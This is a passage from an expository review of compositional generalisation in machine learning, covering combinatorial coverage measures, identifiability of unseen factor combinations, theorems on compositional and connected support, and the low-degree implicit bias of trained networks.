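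The set difference poorly predicted the overall drop in accuracy. The share of combinations in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10% at all angles, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images, rose steadily, from 4% to 28%, as accuracy fell. This correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the map regions, because rotation hardly affects whether a digit has a loop or how much ink it contains.

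Additional training also had different results here than it did with the aircraft. Training on uncovered images alone did not improve accuracy at 60, 75 or 90 degrees, and mixing uncovered images into a random sample made the results worse. Sampling more broadly from the map regions that contained uncovered images did help. Cody and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images were unusual cases from which the network learned little about ordinary rotated digits. On present evidence, coverage is more useful for finding difficult test cases than for choosing training data.

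### What the measures depend on

A dataset can reach 100% coverage of the chosen factors even if they leave out the one that matters. The choice of factors also affects what full coverage means. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, considers tests that disturb both the image and the text. Suppose the image and the text can each be disturbed in five ways, at three strengths. If "image disturbance" and "text disturbance" are two factors with 15 values each, full two-way coverage takes 15 × 15 = 225 tests. If kind and strength are separate factors, there are four factors with 5, 3, 5 and 3 values, and 25 well-chosen tests give full two-way coverage. Those 25 tests include only 25 of the 225 combinations in the larger set.

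Some researchers measure coverage of the activations inside a neural network, so they don't have to name factors. *M³-Test* cites evidence that tests with higher activation coverage do not reliably find more defects.

Continuous values have to be grouped into bins before their combinations can be counted, and the choice of bins affects the measured coverage. With ten bins per factor instead of three, the aircraft study would have had 240 two-way combinations instead of 72, and the same images would probably have covered a smaller share of them. Wide bins can hide a gap between values that a model treats very differently.

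Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tested how much the representation matters on six small datasets, including ones on wine, rice and breast cancer. They measured the gap between the set difference for misclassified cases and that for correctly classified ones. When they transformed the data before binning so that different classes lay further apart, the gap widened in 10 of 18 comparisons, did not change significantly in five and narrowed in three, all on the rice data.

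The gap is hard to interpret because Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations absent from each group of test cases, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations whatever its content. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer cases, so group size alone could explain their finding that the gap grew with accuracy.

A combination also counts as covered whether it appears once or a thousand times. One occurrence is enough to trigger a fault in deterministic software, but Ahamed and colleagues note that a single observation is rarely enough for statistical learning. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that uneven frequencies among combinations could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data might not remove the effect.

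Finally, coverage gives every combination the same weight. In a 2024 talk on satellite images of aircraft, Lanus, Lee and Freeman reported experiments that left values of particular factors out of the training data. Landscape type and hour of day had clear effects on a combined measure of detection performance, but camera angle did not. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the related criticism that combinatorial methods for deep learning have aimed for diverse test inputs without predicting how interactions affect a model's behaviour.

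How much a missing combination matters depends on how the system's factors interact. The 41 measurements that determine an additive ten-factor system cover only 36% of its two-way combinations, and measuring the other 64% would add no information. By contrast, a burglar could try every nine-way combination on Simon's sound safe and still miss the one setting that opens it.

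## What can be inferred about a combination never observed?

Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes on a dry day with light traffic, 14 minutes on a dry day with heavy traffic and 13 minutes on a wet day with light traffic. Nobody has recorded a delivery on a wet day with heavy traffic.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 14 |
| Wet | 13 | ? |

If the effects add up, heavy traffic adds 4 minutes to the original 10 and rain adds 3, so the missing value is 17. If they multiply, it is 10 × 1.4 × 1.3 = 18.2. If rain and heavy traffic can interact in any way, it could be 17, 40 or any other value, since all of them fit the three records. More deliveries of the three recorded kinds would give better estimates of the 10, the 14 and the 13, but they would not narrow the range for the missing value.

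*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in image generation. A training set may contain peacocks and rice in separate pictures but no peacock eating rice. A model can match the training pictures perfectly and still produce anything for the missing combination, depending on its design and training.

Any inference about a missing combination needs an assumption about how the factors combine. If their effects are additive, one can work out exactly which missing combinations can be inferred.

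### Which cells determine the rest

Take a table with a set of rows *A* and a set of columns *B*, and assume that each cell is the sum of a row effect and a column effect:

$$f(a,b) = r_a + c_b$$

The table can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every row and every column, and a line between a row and a column whenever the data contain their shared cell. The observed cells determine all the others if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines links every pair of dots.

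To see why, we can start with a connected graph and set one row effect to zero, because raising all row effects by a constant and lowering all column effects by the same constant changes no cell. Each observed cell in that row then gives a column effect, the observed cells in those columns give more row effects, and continuing this way gives the effect of every row and column. If the graph is not connected, we can add 5 to the row effects in one separate piece and subtract 5 from its column effects without changing any observed cell. But a missing cell that joins a row in this piece to a column outside it rises by 5, so the data cannot determine its value.

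A connected graph needs at least |*A*| + |*B*| − 1 lines. In the driving example, with four kinds of weather and four kinds of road user, seven of the 16 cells can be enough. In a 100 by 100 table, 199 of the 10,000 cells can be.

Which cells are observed matters as much as how many. Suppose a dataset shows cars and cyclists only in clear weather and rain, and pedestrians and horse riders only in fog and snow. That makes eight cells, one more than the minimum, and includes every type of road user and every weather condition. But the graph has two disconnected parts, so the data determine none of the other eight cells. Adding one cell that connects the parts, such as pedestrians in rain, would determine all of them.

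When only the minimum number of cells is observed, measurement errors also accumulate. The forecast of 17 minutes combines three measurements, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its typical error is √3, or about 1.7, times that of a single measurement. In a 4 × 4 table with seven observed cells, a forecast may have to combine all seven, which raises the factor to about 2.6.

The minimum of seven cells is also too few to test the assumption of additivity, because an additive model can fit any values in seven cells that just connect the graph. An eighth cell closes a loop, so the model predicts its value, and measuring that cell can show the prediction to be wrong.

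### When factors interact

If a three-way combination such as snow, night and motorway never occurs in the data, any function that fits the data can be changed by adding some amount to its value in every state that contains this combination. The new function fits equally well because its values in the observed states are the same. The added term depends on only three factors, so a learner that allows third-order interactions must allow it too. The same argument works for any order. A learner that allows interactions of order *t* must therefore see every *t*-way combination at least once to determine the function.

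But seeing each one once is not enough. Take three on-off factors with pairwise interactions and no third-order one. The four states 000, 011, 101 and 110 contain all twelve two-way combinations. The function has seven free coefficients, however (a starting value, three separate effects and three interactions), and four measurements cannot determine seven numbers. The absence of a third-order interaction supplies just one equation:

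$$f(111)+f(100)+f(010)+f(001) = f(000)+f(011)+f(101)+f(110)$$

The four measurements determine the sum of the four missing values but not the individual values. If seven of the eight states have been measured, the equation gives the value of the eighth.

In larger systems the difference is much greater. The 33 settings that cover every three-way combination on the 34-switch control panel would trigger any failure that depends on three switches. But a function of 34 switches with interactions up to third order has 6,580 free coefficients, so 33 exact outputs would leave it almost entirely undetermined. A tester only needs the failure to happen, while a learner also has to work out which of the 5,984 three-way combinations in that setting caused it.

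### Known rules with unknown parts

Addition is only one way to combine parts. Wiedemer and colleagues consider any function of the form

$$f(z) = C\bigl(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\bigr)$$

where each *component function* φ processes one part and the *composition function C* puts the results together. In their pictures of two shapes, each φ draws one shape and *C* lays one drawing over the other.

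A model that matches *f* perfectly on the training distribution provably also matches it on new combinations, under three main conditions. The model must use the same *C* as the true process. Every value of every component must occur in training (*compositional support*). The training cases must also vary enough to reveal each component separately (*sufficient support*). The theorem also has technical conditions, including smoothness and a starting point where the model's components agree with the true ones.

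Pictures of two overlapping shapes illustrate sufficient support. If the shapes are always in nearly the same place, the front one hides part of the back one, and more such pictures will not show the hidden part. For sufficient support, the data must include each back shape with the front shape in enough different positions that every pixel of the back shape is visible at least once.

The proof recovers the slope of each component function from the training data, then adds up the slopes from the starting point. This works only along an unbroken range of values. If the data fell into two separate blocks, like the weather data above, they would again not determine the offset between the blocks.

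Wiedemer and colleagues tested the conditions on networks with the overlay rule built in. When the two shapes had similar properties in every training picture but still varied enough, the networks reached an R² of 0.945 over all combinations. With less variation, parts of the background shape stayed hidden, and the average R² fell to 0.589, with large differences between runs. When the training pictures left out a range of positions for one shape, the errors were concentrated in that range. One version that used transparency scored 0.979 even though no dataset could give it sufficient support, so the conditions, though sufficient for generalisation, are not always necessary.

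This theorem depends mostly on the shared composition function. As Wiedemer and colleagues point out, every function has a trivial compositional form, in which the component functions pass their inputs on unchanged and *C* is the whole function. Knowing *C* would then mean already knowing the answer. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) reports a similar result for language, shown by Zadrozny in 1994, that one can define a compositional semantics for any assignment of meanings without necessarily gaining the ability to handle unknown combinations of known parts. Calling a domain compositional therefore implies nothing about its missing combinations.

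Kong and colleagues allow more complicated interactions by breaking concepts into smaller modules. If no training picture shows a peacock eating rice, a model can still learn how a beak picks up rice from pictures of chickens, and learn the tail from pictures of peacocks. Their theorem covers a new combination if the inputs each module needs have occurred together in some training case, which can be a different case for each module. This is easier when modules have few inputs, for the same reason that low-order combinations are easier to cover. The theorem assumes that beaks work the same way in both birds, which pictures of chickens cannot establish.

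### When the parts are hidden

The learner in these examples knows which parts make up each case. *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that has to discover them. A "teacher" network mixes a few modules from a fixed pool to form its weights, and each mixture defines a task. A "student" network sees inputs and outputs for many tasks, but not which modules the teacher mixed.

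In an example from Schug and colleagues, there are six modules, and each task mixes two. The student trains on mixtures of modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. It can learn all of these perfectly and still fail on a mixture of 1 and 6, although both modules occurred in training. This is possible because a network's hidden units can be in any order without changing its output. Within each group of three modules, the overlapping tasks force the student to use one consistent order, but no task forces it to use the same order for both groups. When training also includes mixtures of 3 and 4, the student has to use one order throughout, and it can solve every mixture of the six modules. Schug and colleagues call this condition *connected support*. It is equivalent to the connected graph condition, with the order of the hidden units in place of the constant offset.

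Their theorem guarantees generalisation to all mixtures if the support is compositional and connected, the student has the same dimensions as the teacher, and the student fits the training tasks perfectly. The number of tasks needed grows only linearly with the number of modules. In the six-module example, 15 tasks would be enough, with three chosen at random from each of the five pairs. The researchers also constructed counterexamples where generalisation fails when the support is not compositional or not connected, or when the student has a different number of hidden units.

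The theorem assumes unlimited examples for each task and does not guarantee that ordinary training will find the perfect student. In experiments, students recovered the teacher's modules well from connected tasks and noticeably worse from disconnected ones. Having far too many spare modules or hidden units also made recovery worse when the tasks were discrete mixtures. Even students that had recovered the modules became less accurate on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had.

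### From a few tasks to very many

A learner can handle unseen combinations more easily if it can see the result of each step. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible operations at each step, which makes *D*^*T* possible tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can handle a new task from this family, with probability at least 98%, after training on about *D* ln(100*DT*) randomly chosen tasks.

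The chance that *n* random tasks never use a particular operation at a particular step is (1 − 1/*D*)^*n*, which is at most e^(−*n*/*D*). There are *DT* pairs of an operation and a step, so the chance that any of them is missing is at most *DT* e^(−*n*/*D*). This bound falls to 1% when *n* = *D* ln(100*DT*). With 15 operations and seven steps, 139 random tasks from a family of about 171 million are enough to include every pair with at least 99% probability.

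The learner has to see every operation at every step, but not every combination of operations. The theorem needs no connectivity condition, because the output of each step directly reveals that step's operation, much like the clicks of Simon's defective safe. It also assumes that different operations have distinguishable outputs, that the learner chooses among finitely many hypotheses, and that it has unlimited examples of each training task.

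Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Each task had a secret set of positions in a string of bits, and the model had to determine whether the number of ones in those positions was odd. It received worked examples of the task before answering. There are 6,435 possible tasks with 15 bits and seven secret positions. After training on about 122 of them, the model was more than 95% accurate on unseen tasks when the examples showed the running result after each secret position. In a smaller version with ten bits and two secret positions, a model given only final answers did little better than chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many tasks it had trained on.

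In another experiment, there were three secret positions among ten bits. When the researchers removed every training task that included both position 4 and position 6, the model still reached 96.2% accuracy on those tasks. When they then removed only the tasks with position 5 as the second secret position, accuracy on these was 45.6%, about the level of guessing, even though position 5 had occurred at other steps. The first test removed a combination, while the second removed a value of one factor, the operation at the second step.

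The logarithm in the formula did not always hold in practice. When the tasks were chains of translations between languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain. The researchers suggest that errors build up from step to step, which their theorem does not account for.

### No method is best for every rule

All of these theorems restrict how the parts may combine. *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens without any such restriction. Its framework has two factors, some of whose combinations occur in training, and a *composition rule* that converts cases of one combination into cases of another. A rule for pictures might turn a small square into a large circle without changing its colour or position.

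If two learning methods both fit all the training combinations perfectly and choose from equally large sets of functions, their probabilities of finding the correct rule add up to the same total over all possible rules. A method that does better on some rules therefore has to do worse on others. Mathematicians call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*.

The delivery table illustrates the argument. If the missing time is a whole number of minutes from 1 to 60, then 60 possible worlds agree with the three known cells. A method that always answers 17 is right in one of them, and so is a method that always answers 53. A method that picks one of the 60 times at random is right with probability 1/60 in each world, so it is also right in one world on average.

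This sum gives every rule the same weight, however strange. In real traffic, 17 minutes is a much better guess than 53. The theorem shows that no method is best for all conceivable rules, but it doesn't determine which method works best for the rules that actually occur. If Simon was right that most possible interactions are absent, methods that favour simple rules will do well in practice because interactions are sparse in the world, which can't be inferred from the three cells.

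### Systems that defeat every algorithm

Data can also leave gaps between the observed states of a system that changes over time. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024) considers systems in which an unknown rule *F* turns each state into the next. An algorithm receives pairs of successive states, with no limit on their number or precision.

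Its task is to find the system's characteristic patterns, such as cycles and slow declines. For this, researchers often use the *Koopman operator* 𝒦, which replaces a measurement *g* with the value of the same measurement one step later:

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = g(F(x))$$

If 𝒦*g* = λ*g* for some measurement *g*, the value of *g* is multiplied by λ at each step. When λ is complex, its size gives the rate of growth or decay and its angle gives the frequency of a cycle. The algorithm has to find every λ for which this equation holds at least approximately, a set called the approximate point spectrum.

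Colbrook and colleagues proved that for some classes of system, no algorithm converges to the right answer for every member of the class, even as the data grow without limit. Two such classes are the continuous, reversible maps of a disk that preserve area and the smooth, reversible maps of an interval with bounded derivatives. Randomized algorithms cannot guarantee success with a probability above 50%.

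The proof for the disk relies on any algorithm having examined only finitely many points at each stage. The researchers alter the system away from those points, which changes the spectrum drastically but leaves all the data correct. As with the missing fourth cell, the same data therefore fit very different answers. They repeat this at every later stage and arrange the alterations to converge to a single system in the class. The algorithm's answers for that system never settle.

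"Any amount of data" here means that the theorem excludes procedures in which everything grows together towards a single limit. For continuous systems in general, the researchers found a procedure that converges if it takes three limits one after another, starting with the number of records. But the first stage can never be finished because it requires infinitely many records, and no universal rule specifies when to stop it early.

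The problem disappears if the system preserves volume and we know a bound on how far apart neighbouring states can move in one step. A single limit is then enough, and the algorithm also provides error bounds. A bound on this movement exists for every system in this setting, but the algorithm needs it as an input.

The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that every algorithm fails on some system in the class but not how common such systems are. Colbrook and colleagues write that these failures "are not rare pathological cases", and the classes do include widely studied kinds of system. But they construct each bad system to defeat a given algorithm, and there is no reason to expect natural systems to arise that way. For a system with finitely many states, one algorithm is always enough in principle, although there may be far too many states to observe.

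Learning succeeded in their own work on Arctic sea ice, a natural system. Their method used monthly satellite records to forecast which areas would be open water. In tests on data from 2012 to 2020, it was more accurate than a leading deep-learning model and a leading physical model at all lead times from two to six months. The impossibility result therefore rules out a guarantee for whole classes of system, but many individual systems may still be learnable.

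In its account of the paper's 2026 publication in *Nature Communications*, the University of Cambridge suggests that the same instability may explain why chatbots make up facts. This is a conjecture, since the theorem does not cover language models.

### Which assumptions can data check?

Each positive result depends on one or two assumptions that fill the gap left by the missing data.

| Result | Assumption that does most of the work | What data can check |
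|---|---|---|
| Additive table | Rows and columns do not interact | Additivity on closed loops of observed cells |
| Wiedemer and colleagues | The model has the true composition function | Whether that function fits the observed combinations |
| Kong and colleagues | A module works the same way in a new context | Whether it does so in the observed contexts |
| Schug and colleagues | All tasks mix the same modules, and the training tasks are connected | Connectedness, if someone knows which modules each task used |
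| Abedsoltan and colleagues | Each step uses one of a fixed list of operations, and its output is visible | Visibility, and which operations have occurred so far |
| Colbrook and colleagues, single limit | The system preserves volume, and a bound on its rate of change is known | Whether a proposed bound is too low, but never whether it is high enough |

The conditions on the data are easier to check. Given the right factors, one can list the values and combinations that occur and see whether they form a connected graph. The assumptions about how parts combine are harder to check because they must hold for the combinations missing from the data.

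Measuring a random sample of the missing combinations would provide evidence about the rest. If someone measured 60 randomly chosen missing cells of a large table and all of them fitted the rule, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the missing cells break it. Holding back some cells from an existing dataset is easier, but it only tests the kinds of combination that people have been able or willing to record. Doctors avoid prescribing two drugs together if they suspect a dangerous interaction, so the pairs missing from medical records are more likely to interact than the pairs in them.

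## What do trained networks assume about missing combinations?

A neural network has so many adjustable weights that many different functions can usually fit its training data, and these functions give different outputs for combinations missing from the data. Training produces only one of them, and a training method's tendency to produce some of them rather than others is its *implicit bias*. This bias results from the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure, which is usually *gradient descent*, a method that changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training data. For the delivery on a wet day with heavy traffic, the implicit bias would determine whether a network that fits the three known cells predicts 17 minutes or 40.

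### A majority vote with missing cases

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied this bias for factors with two values, coded as +1 and −1. There is exactly one way to write a function of *d* such factors as a weighted sum of products:

$$f(x) = \sum_{T} \hat f(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i$$

This is the *Fourier–Walsh expansion*. The sum runs over all groups *T* of factors, including the empty group, whose product is 1. The weight *f̂*(*T*) is the average, over all 2^*d* inputs, of *f* times the product of the factors in *T*. A product of *t* factors has degree *t*. This expansion measures effects from an average instead of the reference state used in the earlier one, but the highest order of interaction is the same in both.

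For three voters who each vote +1 or −1, the majority is

$$\text{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$$

Suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Then at least one of (1 − *x*₁) and (1 − *x*₂) is always zero, so their product is zero too. Multiplying out gives *x*₁*x*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which holds in every training case. A learner can therefore replace *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ − *x*₃ and still fit the data perfectly. The result has degree two instead of three:

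$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)$$

| Votes of 1, 2 and 3 | In training? | Majority | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, either | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 2 disagree, 3 votes +1 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 2 disagree, 3 votes −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | No | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | No | −1 | −3 |

When the first two voters both vote −1 and the third votes +1, *g* gives the wrong winner. When all three vote −1, *g* equals −3, which has the right sign but is not a possible result.

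The function *g* is the *minimum-degree interpolator* for these data. Of all the functions that fit every training case (the interpolators), it has the smallest sum of squared weights at the highest degree, with ties broken by the same sum at the next degree down, and so on. Other functions of degree two also fit the six training cases, such as *g* + *c*(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) for any number *c*. But the added term increases the sum at degree two by *c*², so *c* must be zero in the minimum-degree interpolator.

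Abbe and colleagues tested the example with 40 inputs, but only the three votes affected the output. They trained four types of model on 32,768 random cases, leaving out those where voters 1 and 2 both voted −1. One type learned *g*, and a transformer came close. The other two types kept a larger part of the three-way product. None recovered the majority rule, even though it treats all three voters alike and is therefore more symmetric than *g*.

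### Why training favours low degrees

The model that learned *g* was a *random-features model*. Its first layer consists of neurons with random weights that never change, and training only adjusts how much each neuron contributes to the output. With *d* inputs, a product of *t* inputs has a squared weight of about *d*^(−*t*) in a typical neuron's response. The output weights therefore have to be large to produce a high-degree term. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights. Apart from constant factors, it minimises

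$$\sum_T d^{|T|}\,\hat f(T)^2$$

where |*T*| is the number of factors in the group. With 40 inputs, the majority function costs 40³ × ¼ + 40 × ¾ = 16,030 by this measure, while *g* costs only 40² × ½ + 40 × 1½ = 860. If the three votes were the only inputs, both functions would cost 9, so the preference for *g* depends on the presence of many irrelevant inputs.

The evidence is weaker for other models.

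| Model | Evidence for a low-degree preference |
|---|---|
| Random-features models with few relevant inputs among very many | Proved, for suitable neuron response functions |
| Two types of linear network with one input frozen in training | Proved for linear targets, under conditions on the starting weights |
| Transformers in which every position can use every other | Observed, strong |
| Fully connected networks, and very wide two-layer networks in the "mean-field" scaling | Observed, partial |
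| Transformers in which each position can use only earlier ones | Observed in most tests, absent in some |
| Transformers whose inputs have more than two values | Present in a test with five values, absent in one with three |

The preference also depends on how the model is trained and how many inputs it has. In fully connected networks, larger training steps left more of the high-degree term in place, although the low-degree version still had the greater weight in every test. When the target was a product of four inputs with one frozen at +1, a transformer with no other inputs nearly recovered the full product, but it soon lost the frozen factor when the researchers added irrelevant inputs.

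Language models that write from left to right use transformers in which each position can use only earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on the product of two of 16 inputs, with one of the two fixed at +1, and tested eight arrangements of the relevant inputs. Without position embeddings, the numbers that mark where each input stands, the models kept about half of the full product in two arrangements and 15% or less in the others. With position embeddings, they kept at most 17% in any arrangement.

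Inputs with more than two values can change the result entirely. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer to multiply two inputs that could each be −1, 0 or 1. At least one of the two was always 1 in training, so the linear function *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 fits all the data. The transformer instead settled close to a function of degree four:

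$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2+x_1x_2-x_1^2-x_2^2+x_1^2x_2^2)$$

This equals the smaller of the two inputs for all nine pairs of values, although it looks complicated. The transformer had therefore learned a simple rule, but polynomial degree doesn't measure this kind of simplicity. The transformer was still wrong for three of the four unseen pairs, and the linear function would have been wrong for all four.

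Pushkin and colleagues proved that the low-degree preference returns for random-features models if the values are coded as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With two values, these points are the codes +1 and −1.

Position embeddings also affect which functions count as low-degree. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified transformer. With absolute embeddings, every pair of positions has its own weight, and the weights between positions beyond the training length stay at zero. With relative embeddings, pairs at the same distance share a weight, so what the model learns on short inputs can carry over to longer ones. Ordinary relative embeddings were not enough for full transformers adding numbers with unaligned digits. After training on four-digit addition,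 a model that used them failed on five digits. A version that also measured distances from markers such as the plus sign was almost perfect after 200,000 training steps.

### High-order interactions are slow to learn

Networks can take a very long time to find a high-order interaction even when the data contain every combination. The standard test is *parity*, the product of several ±1 inputs. As with the dials of Simon's sound safe, no smaller group of the inputs gives any information about the product.

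Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared two functions of four relevant inputs hidden among *d* inputs:

$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

Both contain the same fourth-order interaction, but the second, called a *staircase*, also contains lower-order terms that lead up to it. The first term lets the network find *z*₁ quickly. Once the network responds to *z*₁, the second term gives it a clear signal about *z*₂, and so on. The network learns the staircase in about *d* steps, using a new example at each step.

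To learn the four-way parity, the network has to find all four inputs together. At the start of training, the signal pointing to them is only about *d*^(−3/2) in size. Detecting a signal of size *s* takes roughly 1/*s*² noisy examples, so the network needs about *d*³ steps. With *d* = 100 inputs, that is a million steps instead of 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The general measure is the *leap*. Put the terms of a function in the order that keeps the number of new inputs per term as low as possible. The leap *L* is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the four-way parity. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of steps grows as

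$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

They proved a version of this for one class of functions with normally distributed inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. In a simulation with 100 inputs, the target was a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The network learned these products one after another, with long periods in between when its error hardly changed. Reusing examples may reduce the amount of data needed to about *d*^(*L*/2) when *L* is at least 2, but this is also a conjecture.

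The majority function has a leap of only 1, because its three single-vote terms each add one voter and the three-way product adds no new ones. It is therefore easy to learn when all eight cases occur, and the error in *g* comes entirely from the missing cases.

Both problems can occur with parity. Suppose the target is the product of 15 inputs, but no training case has more than ten inputs equal to −1. In their study of unseen inputs, Abbe and colleagues prove that a polynomial of degree ten fits all these cases. Its mean squared error over all possible inputs exceeds 1,002,001, although every correct answer is +1 or −1. In their experiments with a fully connected network, the learned weight on the full product shrank as they lowered the limit on the number of −1s.

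They also used this behaviour to speed up learning. Their *Degree-Curriculum* starts with cases that have few −1s, which simple functions can fit, and gradually adds cases with more. Each stage brings in higher-degree terms that build on those already learned. A fully connected network learned the parity of 30 inputs this way, but failed with ordinary training, even with 100,000 examples.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

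Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, developed a theory for factors with any number of values. It covers *kernel models* (including random-features models), which keep a fixed representation of the inputs and predict from similarities to the training cases. The theory assumes that the similarity between two cases depends only on how many values they share.

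Under this assumption, the model predicts a new case by adding up learned amounts, one for each value or combination of values that the case shares with some training case. Combinations that never occurred in training add nothing. If a case consists of two values that never occurred together in training, the model can only add up their separate effects.

These models therefore cannot learn some simple relations. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model has to give a high score to pairs from the same group. If the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C are all new, each score is a sum of one amount for the first item and one for the second. The scores of A–C and D–F then add up to the same total as the scores of A–F and D–C, so the first two cannot both be high while the last two are both low. The model can still learn an ordering such as "A is larger than C", because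 it only has to give each item a size.

Even when adding separate effects is the right rule, a model may not learn it fully. In one task, the model had to predict the sum of two symbols' hidden values, which ranged from −4 to 4. The training data contained every pair in which at least one symbol was worth 0. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's worked example, the representation gave each symbol a strength of 0.4 and the pair as a whole 0.2.

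To fit 3 + 0 = 3 with the smallest weights, the model divides the answer in proportion to these strengths. It attributes 2 to the symbol worth 3 and the remaining 1 to the pair "3 and 0". It treats 4 + 0 the same way, attributing 2⅔ to the symbol worth 4. The model has no memorised amount to add for the new pair 3 + 4, so it predicts 2 + 2⅔ = 4⅔ instead of 7. This is a *memorisation leak*, because the model has attributed to memorised pairs part of what it should have learned about the symbols.

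If *S* is the strength of a single symbol and the training data include all pairs with any of *p* chosen values, the theory predicts that the model multiplies the correct sum by

$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

provided that the chosen values average zero, as do all the values together. With *S* = 0.4, the factor is 0.67 for one chosen value and 0.86 for three. More training pairs therefore reduce the error, but it disappears completely only at *S* = 0.5, when the representation contains no pairs at all. Such a model couldn't learn any interaction, even one in its training data.

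The other failure, *shortcut bias*, occurred in a task with a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determined whether the answer was category 1 or 2, and in context 2 the second feature did. Each feature had six values, three for each category. The training data left out every case in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1.

In the training cases, a model can use a shortcut: ignore the features, answer "1" in context 1 and "2" in context 2, and be right two-thirds of the time. It can then memorise the exceptions. But the shortcut is wrong in every missing case, because the correct answer there is 2 in context 1 and 1 in context 2. Some kernel models got all the missing cases right and others got them all wrong, depending on how strongly their representation encoded pairs of values. When the training data included five of the nine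 missing feature pairs, the shortcut worked only 9/16 of the time and far more models learned the correct rule.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested deep networks, whose representations do change during training. They trained three common types of image network on combined images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. On new pairs in the addition task, the predictions were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small. Larger training sets reduced the shrinkage, as the theory predicts. In the context task, the networks did worse than chance when all nine feature pairs were missing and better than chance in the easier versions. The theory matches the direction of these effects but does not bound their size in deep networks. The researchers did not test large language models.

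### When a low-order guess works

A network with a low-degree preference will ignore a factor that never varies in training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) first proposed this preference in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* and calculated the error it causes. For a function with answers +1 and −1, the share of wrong answers on the unseen inputs equals the factor's *influence*, the probability that changing this factor alone would change the answer. For example, if the right braking decision on a dry road is also right in 95% of the same situations on a wet road, a network that learned only on dry roads and ignores the weather will get 5% of wet-road decisions wrong.

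The error was larger in their own example. The correct answer was *x*₂*x*₃ when *x*₁ was +1, and *x*₃*x*₄ when it was −1. With *x*₂ frozen at +1 in training, the low-degree function gives the wrong answer for half of the unseen inputs. A model that answered 0 for all of them would have half the mean squared error. A preference for low-degree functions therefore does not make a model's predictions more cautious on unfamiliar inputs.

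Most of the software failures Kuhn and colleagues collected involved only one or two factors, and Simon argued that most possible interactions are absent. If other systems are similar, a guess based on low-order interactions will usually be close for a randomly chosen missing combination. It may be worse for combinations that people avoided because they expected trouble, like the drug pairs missing from medical records.

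An additive model of the pedestrian detector, trained without any rainy nights, would predict a miss rate of 9% for them instead of the actual 15%. Such a model will underestimate any synergy missing from its training data, which matters for the gene experiments discussed later. An additive model of the logarithm of the miss rate would correctly predict 15%.

Developers can also change the preference directly if they know something about the target. In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, the target was a sum of products of three neighbouring inputs on a ring of 15, and training left out all cases where three particular neighbours were all −1. An ordinary transformer did not learn the product of those three. After the researchers added a penalty for any change in the output when the inputs were shuffled, the transformer recovered most of the missing product, and its generalisation error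 fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty helped even though the symmetry is only approximate. Shuffling can change the true answer, because the answer depends on which inputs are neighbours.

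## Does more data, or more varied data, close the gap?

Developers can enlarge a training set by adding more examples of combinations it already contains, which increases the *quantity* of data, or examples of combinations it lacks, which also increases the *variety*. A red circle, for instance, would add variety to a dataset that has red squares but no red circles. In the delivery-time example, more records of the three known cells did not narrow the range for the fourth, so in theory quantity alone should not help.

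Early results with trained networks were mixed. *-CFQ* (2020) evaluated networks that translate questions into formal queries, on tests built from the Compositional Freebase Questions benchmark. New combinations remained difficult at every training size, but larger training sets kept helping. Later experiments varied quantity and variety separately.

### More examples of the same combinations

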